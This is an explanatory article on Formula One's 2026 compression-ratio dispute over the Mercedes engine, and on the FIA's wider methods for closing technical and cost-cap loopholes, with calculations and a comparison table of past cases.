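The 2026 engines have six cylinders and a total swept volume of 1.6 litres, or about 267 cubic centimetres per cylinder. The clearance volume is 17.8 cubic centimetres at a compression ratio of 16:1 and 15.7 at 18:1, a difference of 2.1 cubic centimetres, or less than half a teaspoon. The FIA's *2026 F1 Regulations Section C Technical* (2026) set the bore, the cylinder's inside diameter, at 80 millimetres. With that bore, a piston that rose 0.42 millimetres further would raise the ratio from 16:1 to 18:1.

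A higher ratio lets the burning gas expand further and do more work on the piston. In the ideal cycle for a petrol engine, the fraction of the heat that becomes work is

η = 1 − 1 / r^(γ−1)

where γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for cool air and nearer 1.3 for hot combustion gas. Going from 16:1 to 18:1 raises this fraction from 67.0 to 68.5 per cent with the first value and from 56.5 to 58.0 with the second. Either way the engine gets 2 to 3 per cent more work from the same fuel. The FIA caps the energy that flows to the engine as fuel, so on the straights the gain becomes extra power. The combustion engine produces roughly 540 horsepower, and the ideal gain is therefore 12 to 14. A real engine would lose some of that as heat and friction.

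Noble reports in *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* that rivals put the gain at up to 13 horsepower, or 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap. The estimated lap-time gain is plausible but on the high side. One per cent more power makes a car about a third of a per cent faster on a straight. Thirteen horsepower is 1.3 per cent of the power unit's total when the electric motor is at full power, and 2.4 per cent when the combustion engine works alone. A driver who spends 50 seconds of a lap at full throttle would therefore save between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

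### How far the metal grows

Heat normally lowers the compression ratio. The connecting rod, which joins the piston to the crankshaft, gets longer and pushes the piston up, but the engine block expands more and moves the cylinder head away from the piston. Hughes reports in *Advantage Mercedes?* that manufacturers found on their test benches that a 16:1 engine dropped to about 15.4:1 when hot. A former engine chief put the hot ratio at about 15.2:1 in The Race's *Mercedes' F1 rivals might now vote down their own engine proposal*.

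A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The rules require at least 168 millimetres between the crankshaft's axis and the top of the block, and a rod about 120 millimetres long. The piston and the crankshaft's offset make up the other 48. The calculation assumes that the block and pistons are aluminium, which expands by 23 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and that the rod and crankshaft are steel, which expands by 12 millionths. Between 20 and 130 degrees, the block grows by 0.42 millimetres and the parts inside it by 0.25. The piston therefore stops almost 0.18 millimetres further from the head, which adds 0.9 cubic centimetres of clearance and lowers the ratio to 15.3:1.

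To go from 16:1 cold to 18:1 hot, the piston would have to sit 0.42 millimetres closer to the head. A steel rod would need to warm by about 290 degrees to grow that much, even if the block did not expand. With an aluminium block at 130 degrees, the parts inside would have to expand at about twice the rate of aluminium. Ordinary expansion could therefore reduce the usual drop in the ratio as the engine heats up, and with well-chosen materials it might lift the ratio slightly above 16:1, but it could hardly reach 18:1 without some special mechanism.

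### A temperature in the rule

The old rule was a single sentence that limited the compression ratio to 18.0 and did not mention temperature. Its replacement, Article C5.4.3, lowered the limit to 16.0 and added that each manufacturer would write its own measuring procedure, for the FIA to approve, and carry it out "at ambient temperature". GPblog's *Why the FIA has itself to blame for the 2026 engine loophole* compares the two rules and argues that the added wording created the loophole.

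The FIA disagreed, saying in PlanetF1's *F1 2026 engine 'loophole' claims* that the procedure "has remained unchanged", which implies that it had also measured the older engines cold. But the new wording strengthened Mercedes's legal position. A rival could argue under the old text that the limit applied at every temperature and that a cold measurement was only evidence of compliance. With the new text, Mercedes could reply that the cold measurement was part of the limit, much as a wing that passes its load test counts as rigid.

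The general requirement that a car comply at all times, which F1 Oversteer's *‘Senior F1 insiders’ confirm Toto Wolff was right all along* mentions, gave Mercedes's rivals little support, because an engine whose ratio is defined when cold has the same legal ratio on the track as in the garage. Mercedes had the stronger argument on the wording of the rules, but the FIA's aim in lowering the limit weakened its case. The FIA called the lower ratio a key target of the new rules "in order to attract newcomers to the sport". A newcomer such as Audi gained little from a lower limit if an experienced manufacturer could recover the old ratio on the track.

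### What the rivals alleged

According to Autosport, the German publication Motorsport-Magazin broke the story, and suspicion first fell on Mercedes and Red Bull. Engineers who had left the two teams' engine departments had apparently told their new employers about the trick. Audi, Ferrari and Honda complained to the FIA. Red Bull joined them after the first test in Barcelona at the end of January, according to PlanetF1's *Toto Wolff*, leaving Mercedes on its own.

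The accusers disagreed about what the trick was. Hughes describes a connecting rod that lengthens with heat. *F1 compression ratio saga*, a Motorsport.com article, reports a claim that the trick involved a pre-chamber, a small cavity in which combustion begins. In principle, such a cavity could count towards the clearance volume in a slow measurement but fill too slowly to count in a running engine. It would need to hold about two cubic centimetres to account for the whole difference between 16:1 and 18:1.

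They also disagreed on how far the ratio rose. GPFans wrote that it could return to 18:1. *Mercedes faces F1 engine loophole ban for Monaco GP* describes only a way to limit the normal loss of compression. The difference matters because an engine that stayed at 16:1 would be legal hot or cold and would still beat a rival that had dropped to 15.3:1. The table gives the ideal gains for the same 540-horsepower engine.

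| Suspected engine, hot | Engine it is compared with | Extra work from the same fuel | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:1 | 15.3:1 | About 1% | 5 to 6 hp |
| 18:1 | 16:1 | 2.3 to 2.7% | 12 to 14 hp |
| 18:1 | 15.3:1 | 3.2 to 3.8% | 17 to 20 hp |

Toto Wolff, who runs Mercedes, put the gain at two or three horsepower, while Red Bull's Max Verstappen suggested 20 to 30. Both men had an interest in the answer. Wolff's figure would fit an engine that avoided about half of the usual loss. A full 18:1 ratio could only just produce 20 horsepower, and compression alone could not produce 30. The rivals' figure of 13 horsepower is close to the gain from returning from 16:1 to 18:1, so they may have calculated what the trick could be worth rather than measured the Mercedes engine.

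Wolff said "the power unit is legal" and corresponded to how the FIA had written the rules and carried out its checks. His argument addressed the test but not the engine's compression ratio on the track. Coch, in *FIA closes compression ratio loophole with F1 2026 rule change*, notes that Mercedes never denied the allegation "in as many words" and that nobody conclusively proved it. Autosport's *Is F1 engine vote a fair solution* reports Wolff's claim that Mercedes had closely involved the FIA throughout the engine's development. If so, the FIA may have known what the engine did well before rivals complained.

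### From a cold test to a hot one

In December the FIA acknowledged that heat could change an engine's dimensions, but said the rules did not require a hot measurement. It did not rule out a later change. In January, before the Barcelona test, it met the manufacturers to discuss possible methods of hot measurement, but GPFans' *FIA confirm F1 engine update as rivals rage about Mercedes monster* reports that they did not agree to introduce one.

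By the middle of February the FIA and the manufacturers had developed and validated a way to measure how the compression ratio changes with temperature. On 18 February, during the Bahrain tests, the FIA announced an electronic vote on using it. From 1 August, an engine would have to comply both cold and at 130 degrees. According to The Race, technicians would remove the cylinder heads, fit measuring devices and heat the engine in an oven. With the heads off, the test can measure how far the piston rises relative to the block, but it would not detect a cavity in the head.

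The Race's *F1 engine saga 'solution' creates more questions than answers* pointed out that the proposal would not have affected the Mercedes engine for the first 13 races on the original calendar. It would also have done little for Mercedes' rivals. Their engines still had to start from 16:1 cold, so they would drop to about 15.3:1 when hot. Wolff accused the rivals of wanting the FIA to measure engines only when hot, so that theirs could exceed the limit when cold.

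They got much of what they wanted on 28 February, when the FIA announced a compromise under which it would check compression ratios both hot and cold from 1 June, and only hot from 2027. By the rough calculation above, an ordinary engine may then measure about 16.8:1 cold and 16:1 hot. Noble explains that a hot check alone gives rivals more room to raise their ratios than two checks would.

Coch sees a new grey area in the 2027 rule because an engine may exceed 16:1 when cold, but this matters little because cars don't race with cold engines. A stronger objection is that the test temperature of 130 degrees doesn't match racing conditions either. In PlanetF1's *Bernie Collins questions FIA compression ratio test as engine temperature gap emerges*, Collins, a former race strategist, points out that parts of an engine reach 350 to 400 degrees. An oven also heats every part equally, while parts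 of a running engine differ in temperature. If the steel rod in the earlier example ran 100 degrees hotter than the block, it would grow by another 0.14 millimetres and raise the ratio from 15.3 to about 15.9.

From 1 June, the new article also prohibits any component or arrangement of components that "is designed or functions" to raise the ratio above 16.0 in operating conditions. Like the fuel-flow rule that the FIA relied on in 2019, this covers a part's effect as well as its purpose. The ban also applies to engines that pass at 130 degrees but exceed the limit at a higher temperature. To enforce it in those cases, the FIA would need to determine the ratio inside a running engine, which its oven test does not measure.

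The amendment helped Mercedes at first. It stated that until 31 May the limit applied "when the Engine is at ambient temperature", which removed most of the basis for a protest at the opening race in Australia. All the engines the FIA checked there complied.

### The vote, and why Mercedes did not fight it

According to GPFans, the change needed the support of four of the five manufacturers. PlanetF1's *Toto Wolff says Mohammed Ben Sulayem backed Mercedes in engine row* quotes Wolff as saying that it also needed the votes of the FIA and the Formula One Group. Red Bull's switch from Mercedes' side was therefore decisive, since Audi, Ferrari and Honda had only three votes between them.

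The World Motor Sport Council approved the amendments unanimously. The FIA said the manufacturers had also been unanimous on "some aspects", but GPblog's *FIA introduces rule change in regulations concerning Mercedes' power unit 'trick'* notes that the FIA did not specify which. Noble reports that the manufacturers unanimously backed the compression change and that Mercedes did not vote against it.

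Mercedes probably had little to lose from the vote. Wolff said in *Wolff shrugs off e-vote over compression rule* (2026) that the result did not matter to the team, and Mercedes insisted its engine would pass the hot test. F1 Oversteer relays a BBC report that the FIA had already measured the engine cold and at operating temperature and found it under the limit each time. If the report is correct, the engine was not running at 18:1 at 130 degrees. Rivals suspected the FIA had measured it in the wrong conditions.

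An engine could pass the hot test and still have an advantage, because one that stayed close to 16:1 would pass and make about five horsepower more than one that dropped to 15.3:1. This explanation fits the physics, the BBC report and Mercedes's calm better than a return to 18:1 does. If it is correct, the rivals had a reasonable complaint about an engine that was clever but legal.

Mercedes could also have lost if it had fought the test. Wolff said that if the other parties shared an agenda, "then you're screwed", although he also said that Ben Sulayem, the FIA's president, had backed Mercedes. He disagreed with the vote "philosophically" but called the affair a "storm in a teacup". Refusing a test that the team expected to pass would only have made its engine look more suspicious. The risk extended to other teams as well. AP's *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026) notes that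 Mercedes supplies McLaren, Williams and Alpine. Including its own two cars, Mercedes engines powered eight of the 22 cars on the grid.

### Before and after June

George Russell won in Australia for Mercedes, and Kimi Antonelli won the next four races. The hot test took effect before Monaco, which was the sixth race instead of the eighth because the April races in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were called off. Mercedes stayed in front, and Antonelli won the drivers' championship in Mexico on 1 November with four races to spare. The team secured the constructors' championship a week later.

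These results are poor evidence about compression, because if the engine already passed the hot test, Mercedes had nothing to change in June and its form would have continued whether or not the engine had an advantage. McLaren is a more useful comparison because it used the same engine. By mid-June the Mercedes was on average 0.4 seconds a lap faster than the McLaren in qualifying, according to figures in The Race's *The figures that show how ludicrous Red Bull benchmark status is*. The McLaren was almost exactly level with the Ferrari, and the Red Bull was a quarter of a second behind them. Much of Mercedes's lead must therefore have come from the rest of the car, or from how the team used the engine and battery. McLaren won its first race of the season in Hungary in July, nearly two months after the new test began.

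### The FIA's comparison of the engines

In June 2026 the FIA finished a separate comparison of the engines, which ranked Red Bull's first. The comparison was part of Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities (ADUO), which allows manufacturers with weaker engines extra upgrades to help them catch up. Otherwise, manufacturers can make only limited changes to the design the FIA approved before the season. A manufacturer whose engine is 2 to 4 per cent less powerful than the best gets one extra upgrade for the current season and one for the next. A manufacturer whose engine is more than 4 per cent behind gets two for each.

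The FIA's *Power Ups* (2026) explains that the index covers only the combustion engine. Sensors measure torque and speed at the shaft, which give the total power, and the FIA adjusts for the power the electric motor adds or absorbs. Manufacturers submit maps of the electrical system's losses for this adjustment.

The first comparison ran from Australia to Canada, so it ended before the hot test. Mercedes earned one upgrade, and Ferrari, Honda and Audi earned two each. The FIA published the second comparison on 26 August, and it left the allocation unchanged, according to Autosport's *Red Bull officially named F1's best engine* (2026). Hunt (2026) says in *Flawed Formula* that the third and last comparison of the season, in November, also left it unchanged.

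The unchanged bands are evidence against a large loss of power in June. If the hot test had reduced Mercedes' power by 13 horsepower, or 2.4 per cent, its engine, already 2 to 4 per cent behind Red Bull's, would have fallen more than 4 per cent behind and qualified for a second upgrade, unless Red Bull had lost power as well. The Race's *What F1's new engine verdict has* says the second period covered only the races from Monaco to Hungary. Autosport says it included every race since Australia. If so, the earlier races would have hidden part of any loss. A change of two or three horsepower would not have shown up in either case.

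The FIA ranked Red Bull's combustion engine as the most powerful, so a compression trick probably did not give Mercedes the top engine. But the ranking doesn't disprove the allegation, because Mercedes could have gained from compression and still trailed if Red Bull did something else better. The top two manufacturers were also the two that the first reports accused. This is consistent with both having found the trick, but they may simply have built good engines.

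Red Bull rejected the finding. In *Red Bull explains FIA engine review* (2026), its team principal, Laurent Mekies, said there was "no single data sample" that showed its engine ahead of Mercedes's. The team asked for a review, but the FIA stood by its analysis, which Nikolas Tombazis called "incredibly robust". In July Mekies agreed with Wolff that Mercedes had the strongest power unit, and said Mercedes had an advantage on the straights at most races. The FIA and Mekies can both be right, because the FIA's index leaves out the electrical half of the power unit. A car that recovers more energy under braking, or uses it at better moments, can be faster on the straights with a weaker combustion engine.

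Mekies had a reason to play down his own engine, and so did every other manufacturer. The Race reports that Mercedes could spend an extra $3 million for each period in which it was 2 to 4 per cent behind, and it also got more hours on the test bench, while Red Bull, as the benchmark, got neither. A manufacturer with a comfortable lead could in principle run its engine below full power to look worse, although there is no published evidence that Mercedes did. Mekies said Red Bull did not oppose the system's structure. Any change would need support from a majority of manufacturers, and Red Bull's rivals were benefiting from the existing rules. Hunt reports that the FIA nevertheless plans to change how it measures the engines for 2027.

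## The FIA's general defences against loopholes

The hot compression test closed a gap in one rule, but the FIA also has defences that do not depend on knowing what a team has built. It confines bodywork to fixed spaces, searches its own drafts for gaps, and tells officials to interpret each rule according to its purpose. It can also demand access to a team's computers, and it limits the money and testing that teams can use to find new loopholes.

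### Boxes for bodywork

The bodywork rules of 2009 mostly set limits on what teams could build, so a shape that the drafters had not imagined was usually legal. Since 2022 the rules have described the pieces of bodywork that a car may have and given each its own box, called a reference volume. A part that matches none of the descriptions has no reference volume, so the car may not carry it.

Inspectors check each team's computer models against the boxes. The 2022 rules let the finished bodywork differ from its model by up to three millimetres. They also stopped teams from relying on a surface that lay exactly on a limit, unless a rule required it, because no factory can place a surface that precisely. This addressed Red Bull's complaint about "infinite precision" in the double-diffuser case.

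The rules also limit how sharply bodywork can curve, because a box doesn't control the shape of what is inside it. On most of the sidepod, the bodywork beside the driver that houses the radiators, the radius must be at least 50 millimetres where the surface curves inwards and 75 millimetres where it curves outwards, according to The Race's *The unusual Red Bull F1 design that's legal*. Engineers would prefer sharp edges there because air rolls off them into a vortex, a tight spiral that can stop the rear tyre's turbulent air from getting under the floor.

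At the 2026 Miami Grand Prix, the back of Red Bull's sidepod joined the floor at a sharp edge instead of in a smooth curve. The radius limits covered only "aerodynamic surfaces", meaning those still in contact with the outside air after a team has trimmed and joined the separate parts of its model. Red Bull divided the bodywork so that the sharp edge fell where two parts of the floor corner met. The edge therefore counted as a joint, which had no minimum radius. In 2009 the judges had used much the same logic when they ruled that a space between two surfaces was not a hole in either. Although Red Bull's design went against the intention of the rules, the FIA cleared it and said it would watch whether other teams took the idea further.

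Red Bull found another way to sharpen the sidepod in time for the Austrian Grand Prix in June. The rules let teams support the floor with stays, and bodywork close to a stay could have a radius as small as 20 millimetres. Red Bull ran a structural cable along the lower edge of the sidepod and used the smaller radius there, according to the Hungarian report *Betiltják a Red Bull ügyes technikai megoldását 2027-re* (F1VILÁG, 2026). Rounding a right-angled edge to a 75-millimetre radius moves the corner back by 31 millimetres, compared with only eight for a 20-millimetre radius.

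Audi had copied the idea by the race in Baku. For 2027 the FIA has cut the permitted size of the stay to five millimetres. F1VILÁG calls this effectively a ban, while Hughes (2026), in *Why Red Bull and Audi’s floor stay trick is banned for 2027*, says only that the change will curb the benefit.

Both of Red Bull's designs relied on practical concessions, one made because bodywork has to have joints and the other because a floor may need stays. Mercedes and others used a similar allowance to make winglets out of exhaust supports. Each concession is reasonable by itself, but engineers can also learn from it where the general rule does not apply.

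### Spare space at Monaco

For the Monaco Grand Prix in June 2026, the FIA did not allow straight-line mode on such a tight circuit, so the cars did not need the actuator that opens the rear wing. This left the actuator's box, which extends well above the wing, empty. According to The Race's *McLaren joins Monaco tech trend with intricate winglet* (2026), bodywork that fitted inside the box was legal whether or not it covered an actuator.

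Eight of the eleven teams declared changes to their rear wings in the FIA's *Car Presentation Submissions* (2026), though not all of the changes used the empty box. Mercedes wrote that winglets in this space were attractive because the mechanism was gone and drag matters little at Monaco. *F1 teams exploit rear wing loophole for Monaco* describes eight winglets on the Mercedes, arranged in tiers. Red Bull fitted two between small endplates. Audi declared only that it had removed the actuator to reduce blockage, but the same article describes two small wing elements in its place.

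The FIA had created this opening itself by switching off the mechanism without closing its box. But the winglets still had to fit into a space meant for an actuator. By contrast, the double diffuser's upper deck could rise above the height limit because a lower surface hid it. Boxes can't stop a team from using a permitted space for something unexpected, but they limit how much of the car it can use.

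### Looking for gaps before publication

From 2017 the Formula One Group hired its own engineers, under Ross Brawn and Pat Symonds, to work with the FIA on what became the 2022 rules. Some of them read the drafts as a team would, looking for ways to recover the performance that the drafters wanted to remove. Loopholes are easiest to close at this stage, because no team has yet built a car around them or has a reason to vote to keep them.

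The search missed some important loopholes. When Mercedes appeared at the last test before the 2022 season with extremely narrow sidepods, Brawn admitted that his group had not anticipated the design. That summer Aston Martin found a way to restore the raised edge on the ends of its rear wing, although the new rules called for a smooth curve there to weaken the car's wake. The FIA accepted the design and closed the loophole for 2023. The same rules also allowed the front-wing and floor-edge designs that Nikolas Tombazis later tried and failed to outlaw. Nobody has published a list of the loopholes the search did catch, so outsiders can't tell what share of the total it missed.

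Tombazis had been Ferrari's chief designer before he joined the FIA in 2018, and Tim Goss, who tightened the rules on flexible wings, had been McLaren's technical director. Charlie Whiting had made the same move in 1988, after working as chief mechanic at Brabham, a team known for bold readings of the rules. Someone who has spent years looking for weak wording is well placed to recognise it, but that experience goes out of date. People also move from the FIA to the teams. Marcin Budkowski left the FIA's technical department in 2017 and went to run much of Renault's team. Rival teams objected because his FIA job had given him access to confidential designs.

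### How many teams can block a fix

When a search misses a loophole, the FIA usually needs the teams' votes to close it. The rules carry over from year to year unless someone changes them, so a loophole stays open by default.

The lower voting thresholds reported for the present governance agreement make it harder for teams to protect a loophole. Late changes, including those made during a season, need the stricter majority. Any four of the eleven teams can block a change if that majority is eight, but it takes six teams to block one if the majority is six. For changes that need only an ordinary majority, the number of teams needed to block one has risen from six to eight.

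When only one or two teams use a loophole, the others can now easily outvote them, at least for the bodywork. The double diffuser would have been harder to remove once every team had paid for a copy. The drawback of the lower threshold is that six teams that have simply been beaten can help to outlaw a clever and legal design. A ban also needs the FIA's vote, so the design's survival depends largely on whether the FIA is willing to defend an invention that makes the racing less close.

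### Reading the rules by their purpose

The FIA can interpret the rules without a vote. The preamble to the General Provisions, the FIA's *Section A* (2026), lists eight "Objectives" of the regulations, including safety, sporting fairness, competitive balance, financial stability and preserving Formula One's "unique technology, innovation, and engineering challenge". Article A9.4.3 requires the FIA, the stewards and the courts to interpret and apply the rules consistently, to treat all teams equally and to further these Objectives.

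This gives the rules' purpose more weight than it had in 2009, when the court gave very little to their stated aim. The General Provisions also override the technical rules if the two conflict. But a team with a loophole would argue that there is no conflict, because A9.4.3 only governs how officials read a rule and does not create a new one. A court would probably use the article to choose between two plausible readings, as the 2009 judges said they could do when a text was ambiguous.

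Other parts of Article A9.4 would give the double diffuser's opponents little help. Singular words now generally include the plural, but not in provisions that specify technical characteristics, so lawyers could still argue over "the transition" between the two levels of floor.

No reported decision appears to have relied on A9.4.3. If the FIA thought the article allowed it to reject a design for defeating the aim of a rule, Ferrari's exhaust wing and Red Bull's sidepod edge were obvious candidates in 2026, but it accepted both. The Objectives, however, don't mention exhaust gas or the radius of an edge, and they can conflict. A rival could have cited competitive balance to oppose Ferrari's wing, and Ferrari could have cited innovation to defend it.

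That vagueness is the main argument against purpose clauses. A team commits to a gearbox or chassis many months before the first race, and it can't measure how far a design furthers the image of the championship the way it can measure a radius. The stewards also change from race to race, so two panels could weigh the same Objectives differently.

A purpose clause can also invite favouritism, because almost any ruling against a dominant team improves the competitive balance, at least for a while, and almost any ruling for a struggling manufacturer helps to keep it in the sport. Adrian Newey suspected politics behind the double-diffuser verdict even though the judges had kept close to the text. That suspicion would have been much harder to answer if they had relied on the good of the championship. A9.4.3 requires equal treatment as a safeguard, but nobody could check that the stewards had followed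 it unless they gave detailed reasons.

The clause is still of some use because it adds some risk to a design that everyone knows goes against the aim of a rule. This gives a team another reason to ask the FIA first.

### Officials' discretion in NASCAR

NASCAR, which runs the leading American stock-car championship, gives its officials more discretion. Its rulebook has long used the phrase "except in rare instances", which lets them make exceptions when they think circumstances call for it.

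On the last lap at Martinsville in October 2022, Ross Chastain pressed his car against the outside wall and kept his foot down, using the wall to guide the car through the final corners. He passed five cars and qualified for the championship's deciding race. No rule specifically forbade this, and NASCAR let the result stand. In January 2023 it announced that it would penalise anyone who tried it again, under an existing rule that let it deal with dangerous conduct case by case. This meant NASCAR did not have to write a definition of wall-riding that drivers could work around.

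The same freedom can produce uneven results. In March 2023 NASCAR confiscated modified bonnet vents from all four Hendrick Motorsports cars and one car from a smaller team, Kaulig Racing, and deducted 100 points for each car. Hendrick got all its points back on appeal, but a different panel heard Kaulig's appeal about a week later and returned 25.

Formula One would have to give something up to adopt this approach, because original design work is much of the competition. NASCAR teams buy most of the car from common suppliers and may not alter those parts, so officials who reject an unusual part rarely waste months of design work.

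### Complaints, informants and telephones

The FIA has also made it easier to find out what teams are doing. Under Article A6 of the FIA's General Provisions, a team can report a suspected breach by a rival without waiting for a race. It must act promptly and in good faith, name the rival and the rule, and supply evidence. The team's boss and the director responsible for the relevant area must sign the report. By contrast, Red Bull did not have to accuse anyone when it asked about fuel flow in 2019.

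A complaint costs €10,000, plus a deposit of €40,000. The FIA returns the deposit if it alleges a breach or decides not to investigate, so a team loses it only when the FIA investigates and then alleges no breach. The deposit therefore does little to deter complaints too weak to prompt an investigation, though the amounts hardly matter to a Formula One team. The FIA alone decides whether to investigate and what to do with the findings, and the complainant can't appeal.

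Individuals can report confidentially through a hotline. Teams may not prevent current or former staff from giving the FIA confidential information about compliance. This rule matters because engineers often take knowledge of a trick to their next employer, as they apparently did with the Mercedes engine.

Article A7.14 allows the FIA to grant immunity to "any person" who reveals a breach and cooperates fully. The regulations define "person", without a capital letter, as a human being, so a team apparently can't earn immunity by confessing, although voluntary disclosure can reduce its penalty. Most engineers have little need for immunity, because individuals are liable only where an article specifically says so. It is more useful to a finance director who has signed a false declaration of the team's spending. Engineers are more likely to worry about finding another job, which immunity doesn't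 help with.

During an investigation the FIA can demand telephones, computers and passwords if it has reasonable grounds to expect evidence on the devices. It can demand a private device only if the team had agreed that the owner could use it for work. The team must hand the devices over at once, even if it objects, so that nobody has time to delete anything. The FIA can then copy the data but may not read them until a judge has ruled on the objection.

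If a team refuses without a reasonable excuse to produce a document, the judges may infer that the contents would have hurt its case. A refusal like Benetton's in 1994 to hand over its source code could now count as evidence against the team. The FIA may also now publish a summary of any settlement, including the breach and the sanction, as long as it leaves out confidential information. In 2020, it was unwilling to publish such a summary of its settlement with Ferrari without the team's consent.

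It is hard to tell how well these powers work, because complainants must keep their reports confidential and teams do not announce that they have dropped a plan for fear of an informant. The powers are also aimed at breaches rather than loopholes. The FIA may learn from an engineer's messages that the team knew it was defeating the purpose of a rule, but if the design satisfies the wording, the FIA still has to change the wording.

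### Limits on money and testing

The FIA can also restrict the resources that teams use to develop their ideas. A cost cap has limited most spending on performance since 2021, when it was $145 million. For 2026 the basic figure is $215 million, partly because the FIA changed what counts towards it. The cap excludes drivers' pay and marketing, among other things.

In the cap's first season, 2021, Red Bull exceeded it by about £1.9 million, or 1.6 per cent, and accepted a $7 million fine and a ten per cent cut in its aerodynamic testing for a year. The testing cut probably hurt more, because a rich team can easily pay a fine but cannot buy more wind tunnel time.

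Every team has a limit on aerodynamic testing, and more successful teams are allowed less. Under the scale that began in 2022, the champions received 70 per cent of the standard allowance. Each place further down added five percentage points, up to 115 per cent for tenth. The standard allowance was 320 wind-tunnel runs in each of six periods a year, so the champions had 224 runs per period and the tenth-placed team had 368.

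The results are mixed. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 despite having the smallest allowance, which its penalty reduced further. The effect may have come later, since teams develop a car well before they race it. Red Bull fell to third in 2024. But McLaren won the teams' title that year and again in 2025, despite starting the 2025 season with the smallest allowance.

Teams could also try to exploit the limits on testing. The FIA's operational rules, *Section F* (2026), count each new shape that a team tests. Without further restrictions, a team could put one new part on the left of the car and a different one on the right, and get two results from a single test. The rules therefore require the two sides to match, with a few exceptions, and forbid any attempt to obtain independent results for separate parts of one shape. In a computer simulation, a team could also imitate a different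 shape by altering the conditions at the edges of the existing one, but the FIA counts that as a new shape.

Tests by an outside company count towards the team's allowance if the team receives the results. A team may use only one nominated wind tunnel in a year, with a model no larger than 60 per cent of full size and air no faster than 50 metres a second. Teams must also stop design and development work for two weeks in the summer and nine days from Christmas Eve, and they may not use suppliers to get around the shutdown.

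These limits do less against loopholes than against ordinary development. Finding a gap takes no wind tunnel time, because an engineer can do it by reading the rules, as Honda's engineer reportedly did with the double diffuser. Testing limits slow the work of turning the idea into a good part, but they also slow rivals who want to copy it. In 2009 Renault could spend heavily and race a copy within days of the verdict. A capped team would have to take the money and test runs from other work, so the inventor might keep its advantage for longer.

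### Separating the staff

Teams could also exploit the cost cap itself. Several belong to groups that also work on other projects, such as yachts and bicycles. Rivals suspected that engineers in those divisions were helping the racing team while their pay stayed outside the cap. Noble (2026) acknowledges in *FIA imposes draconian rules on teams to stop cost cap exploitation* that nobody proved this.

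The FIA began in 2023 with a directive, TD45, that made teams account in full for any intellectual property that a technology division passed to the racing team. That left the problem of people who divided their time between the two. If an engineer earns £100,000 and the team declares that a fifth of the work is for Formula One, only £20,000 counts towards the cap, and an auditor can hardly check whether the true share was half. The FIA later ruled that the full salary of anyone who contributed at all to the racing team had to count. But it still had to know who had contributed, and a designer could get useful advice from someone at the next desk without leaving any record.

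In October 2026 the World Motor Sport Council approved 12 pages of new operational rules for 2027. The rules target staff who work on the Formula One project while officially belonging to another department, according to Coop (2026) in *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole*. Formula One staff and staff from other departments may no longer share offices or computer systems. Teams must control access to the restricted areas with electronic locks and keep the entry records for three years. The two groups may use the same wind tunnel or simulator at different times, and they may share a canteen as long as nobody does their main work there.

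Knowledge may pass from the racing team to the other business in limited circumstances, but never the other way. An employee who moves to the racing team must spend three months working for neither side, then a year working only on Formula One. An employee who leaves the racing team needs a new contract and a new email address, can't work on Formula One for a year, and still counts towards the cap for the year of the move.

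The FIA made a similar change in 1994, when it stopped trying to prove that a team had used forbidden software and banned the software from the car. Inspectors can check a door log much more easily than they can trace where an idea came from. But the new rules are expensive for teams that were doing nothing wrong, and several teams resisted them, Noble reports. They also can't stop two engineers from discussing a wing over lunch. The rules forbid passing on that knowledge, but a door log wouldn't record the conversation.

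## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases a rival complained, the FIA closed the loophole within two seasons, and the team kept its results. The table covers 14 devices that teams raced or that rivals suspected them of racing. Time to closure is the time from the device's first race to the date the team had to stop using it, or to the end of the season if the ban started the following year. "Proof" means the FIA could not establish what the car had done.

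| Case | Weak point | Who raised it first | First race to closure | What closed it | Did results stand? | Did the idea return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benetton's launch control, 1994 | Proof | Rivals | 4 months from the race the FIA investigated | Ban on the code itself | Yes | Traction control was legal again from 2001 to 2007 |
| Renault's mass damper, 2005–06 | Wording | Renault, to the FIA | 11 months | Directive, then appeal court | Yes | No, but the related inerter stayed legal until 2021 |
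| Double diffuser, 2009–10 | Wording | Rivals | Two seasons | New rule | Yes | No |
| Red Bull's front wing, 2010 | Test | Rivals | Not closed: it passed the new test | Higher test load | Yes | Yes, repeatedly |
| Blown diffuser, 2010–11 | Wording | FIA (the engine maps) | Two seasons | New rule | Yes | In 2012 and 2026 |
| Coanda exhausts, 2012–13 | Wording | Rivals | Two seasons | New rule | Yes | In 2026 |
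| Red Bull's torque map, 2012 | Wording | FIA | Days | Clarified rule | Yes | Not known |
| Red Bull's front-wing flaps, 2014 | Test | FIA | Not known | Stewards' decision | No | Yes |
| Ferrari's fuel flow, 2019 | Proof | Rivals | About 2 months | Directives, second meter | Yes | Not known |
| Dual-axis steering, 2020 | Wording | Mercedes, to the FIA | 5 months | New rule, written before the first race | Yes | No |
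| McLaren's rear wing, 2024 | Test | Rivals | Weeks after the camera footage | FIA request, then a new test | Yes | FIA tightened the test twice in 2025 |
| Mercedes's compression ratio, 2026 | Test | Rivals | 12 weeks | Hot test and new wording | Yes | Disputed |
| Ferrari's exhaust wing, 2026 | Wording | Ferrari, to the FIA | One season | New rule | Yes | Too early to say |
| Mercedes's diffuser wedges, 2026 | Wording | Ferrari | Three races | Directive | Yes | Too early to say |

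Ferrari's suspected fuel-flow trick is dated to the 2019 Belgian Grand Prix, when the car suddenly improved, according to GPblog's *The biggest regulatory loopholes exploited in modern Formula 1 history*. Nobody has shown that the trick began there, or that it existed.

Only the team with the 2014 flaps lost something it had already earned, and that was two grid positions. A team with a doubtful device can therefore expect to keep its points even if the FIA later bans the device, so the timing of a ban matters. After Kimi Antonelli won the 2026 title, TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) discussed a theory that he had built his lead before the hot compression test began in June. The article accepts that the theory is unproven.

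### Is the FIA faster than in 2009?

The devices of 2020 to 2026 lasted one season at most, while the double diffuser, the blown diffuser and the Coanda exhaust each lasted two. But some older loopholes closed quickly too. Red Bull's torque map survived for days. In 1998, Ferrari and other rivals got the FIA to make McLaren, Williams and Jordan remove an extra brake pedal during a race weekend, as Phillips recalls in *Is the F1 compression ratio issue continuing a decade-long habit?*

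McLaren's 2010 car had an "F-duct" that reduced drag on the straights. The driver covered a small opening in the cockpit with a hand or knee, which sent air through a duct to the rear wing and disturbed the flow over it. The FIA accepted the F-duct for 2010, then banned it for 2011 and introduced the drag reduction system (DRS) to do the same job.

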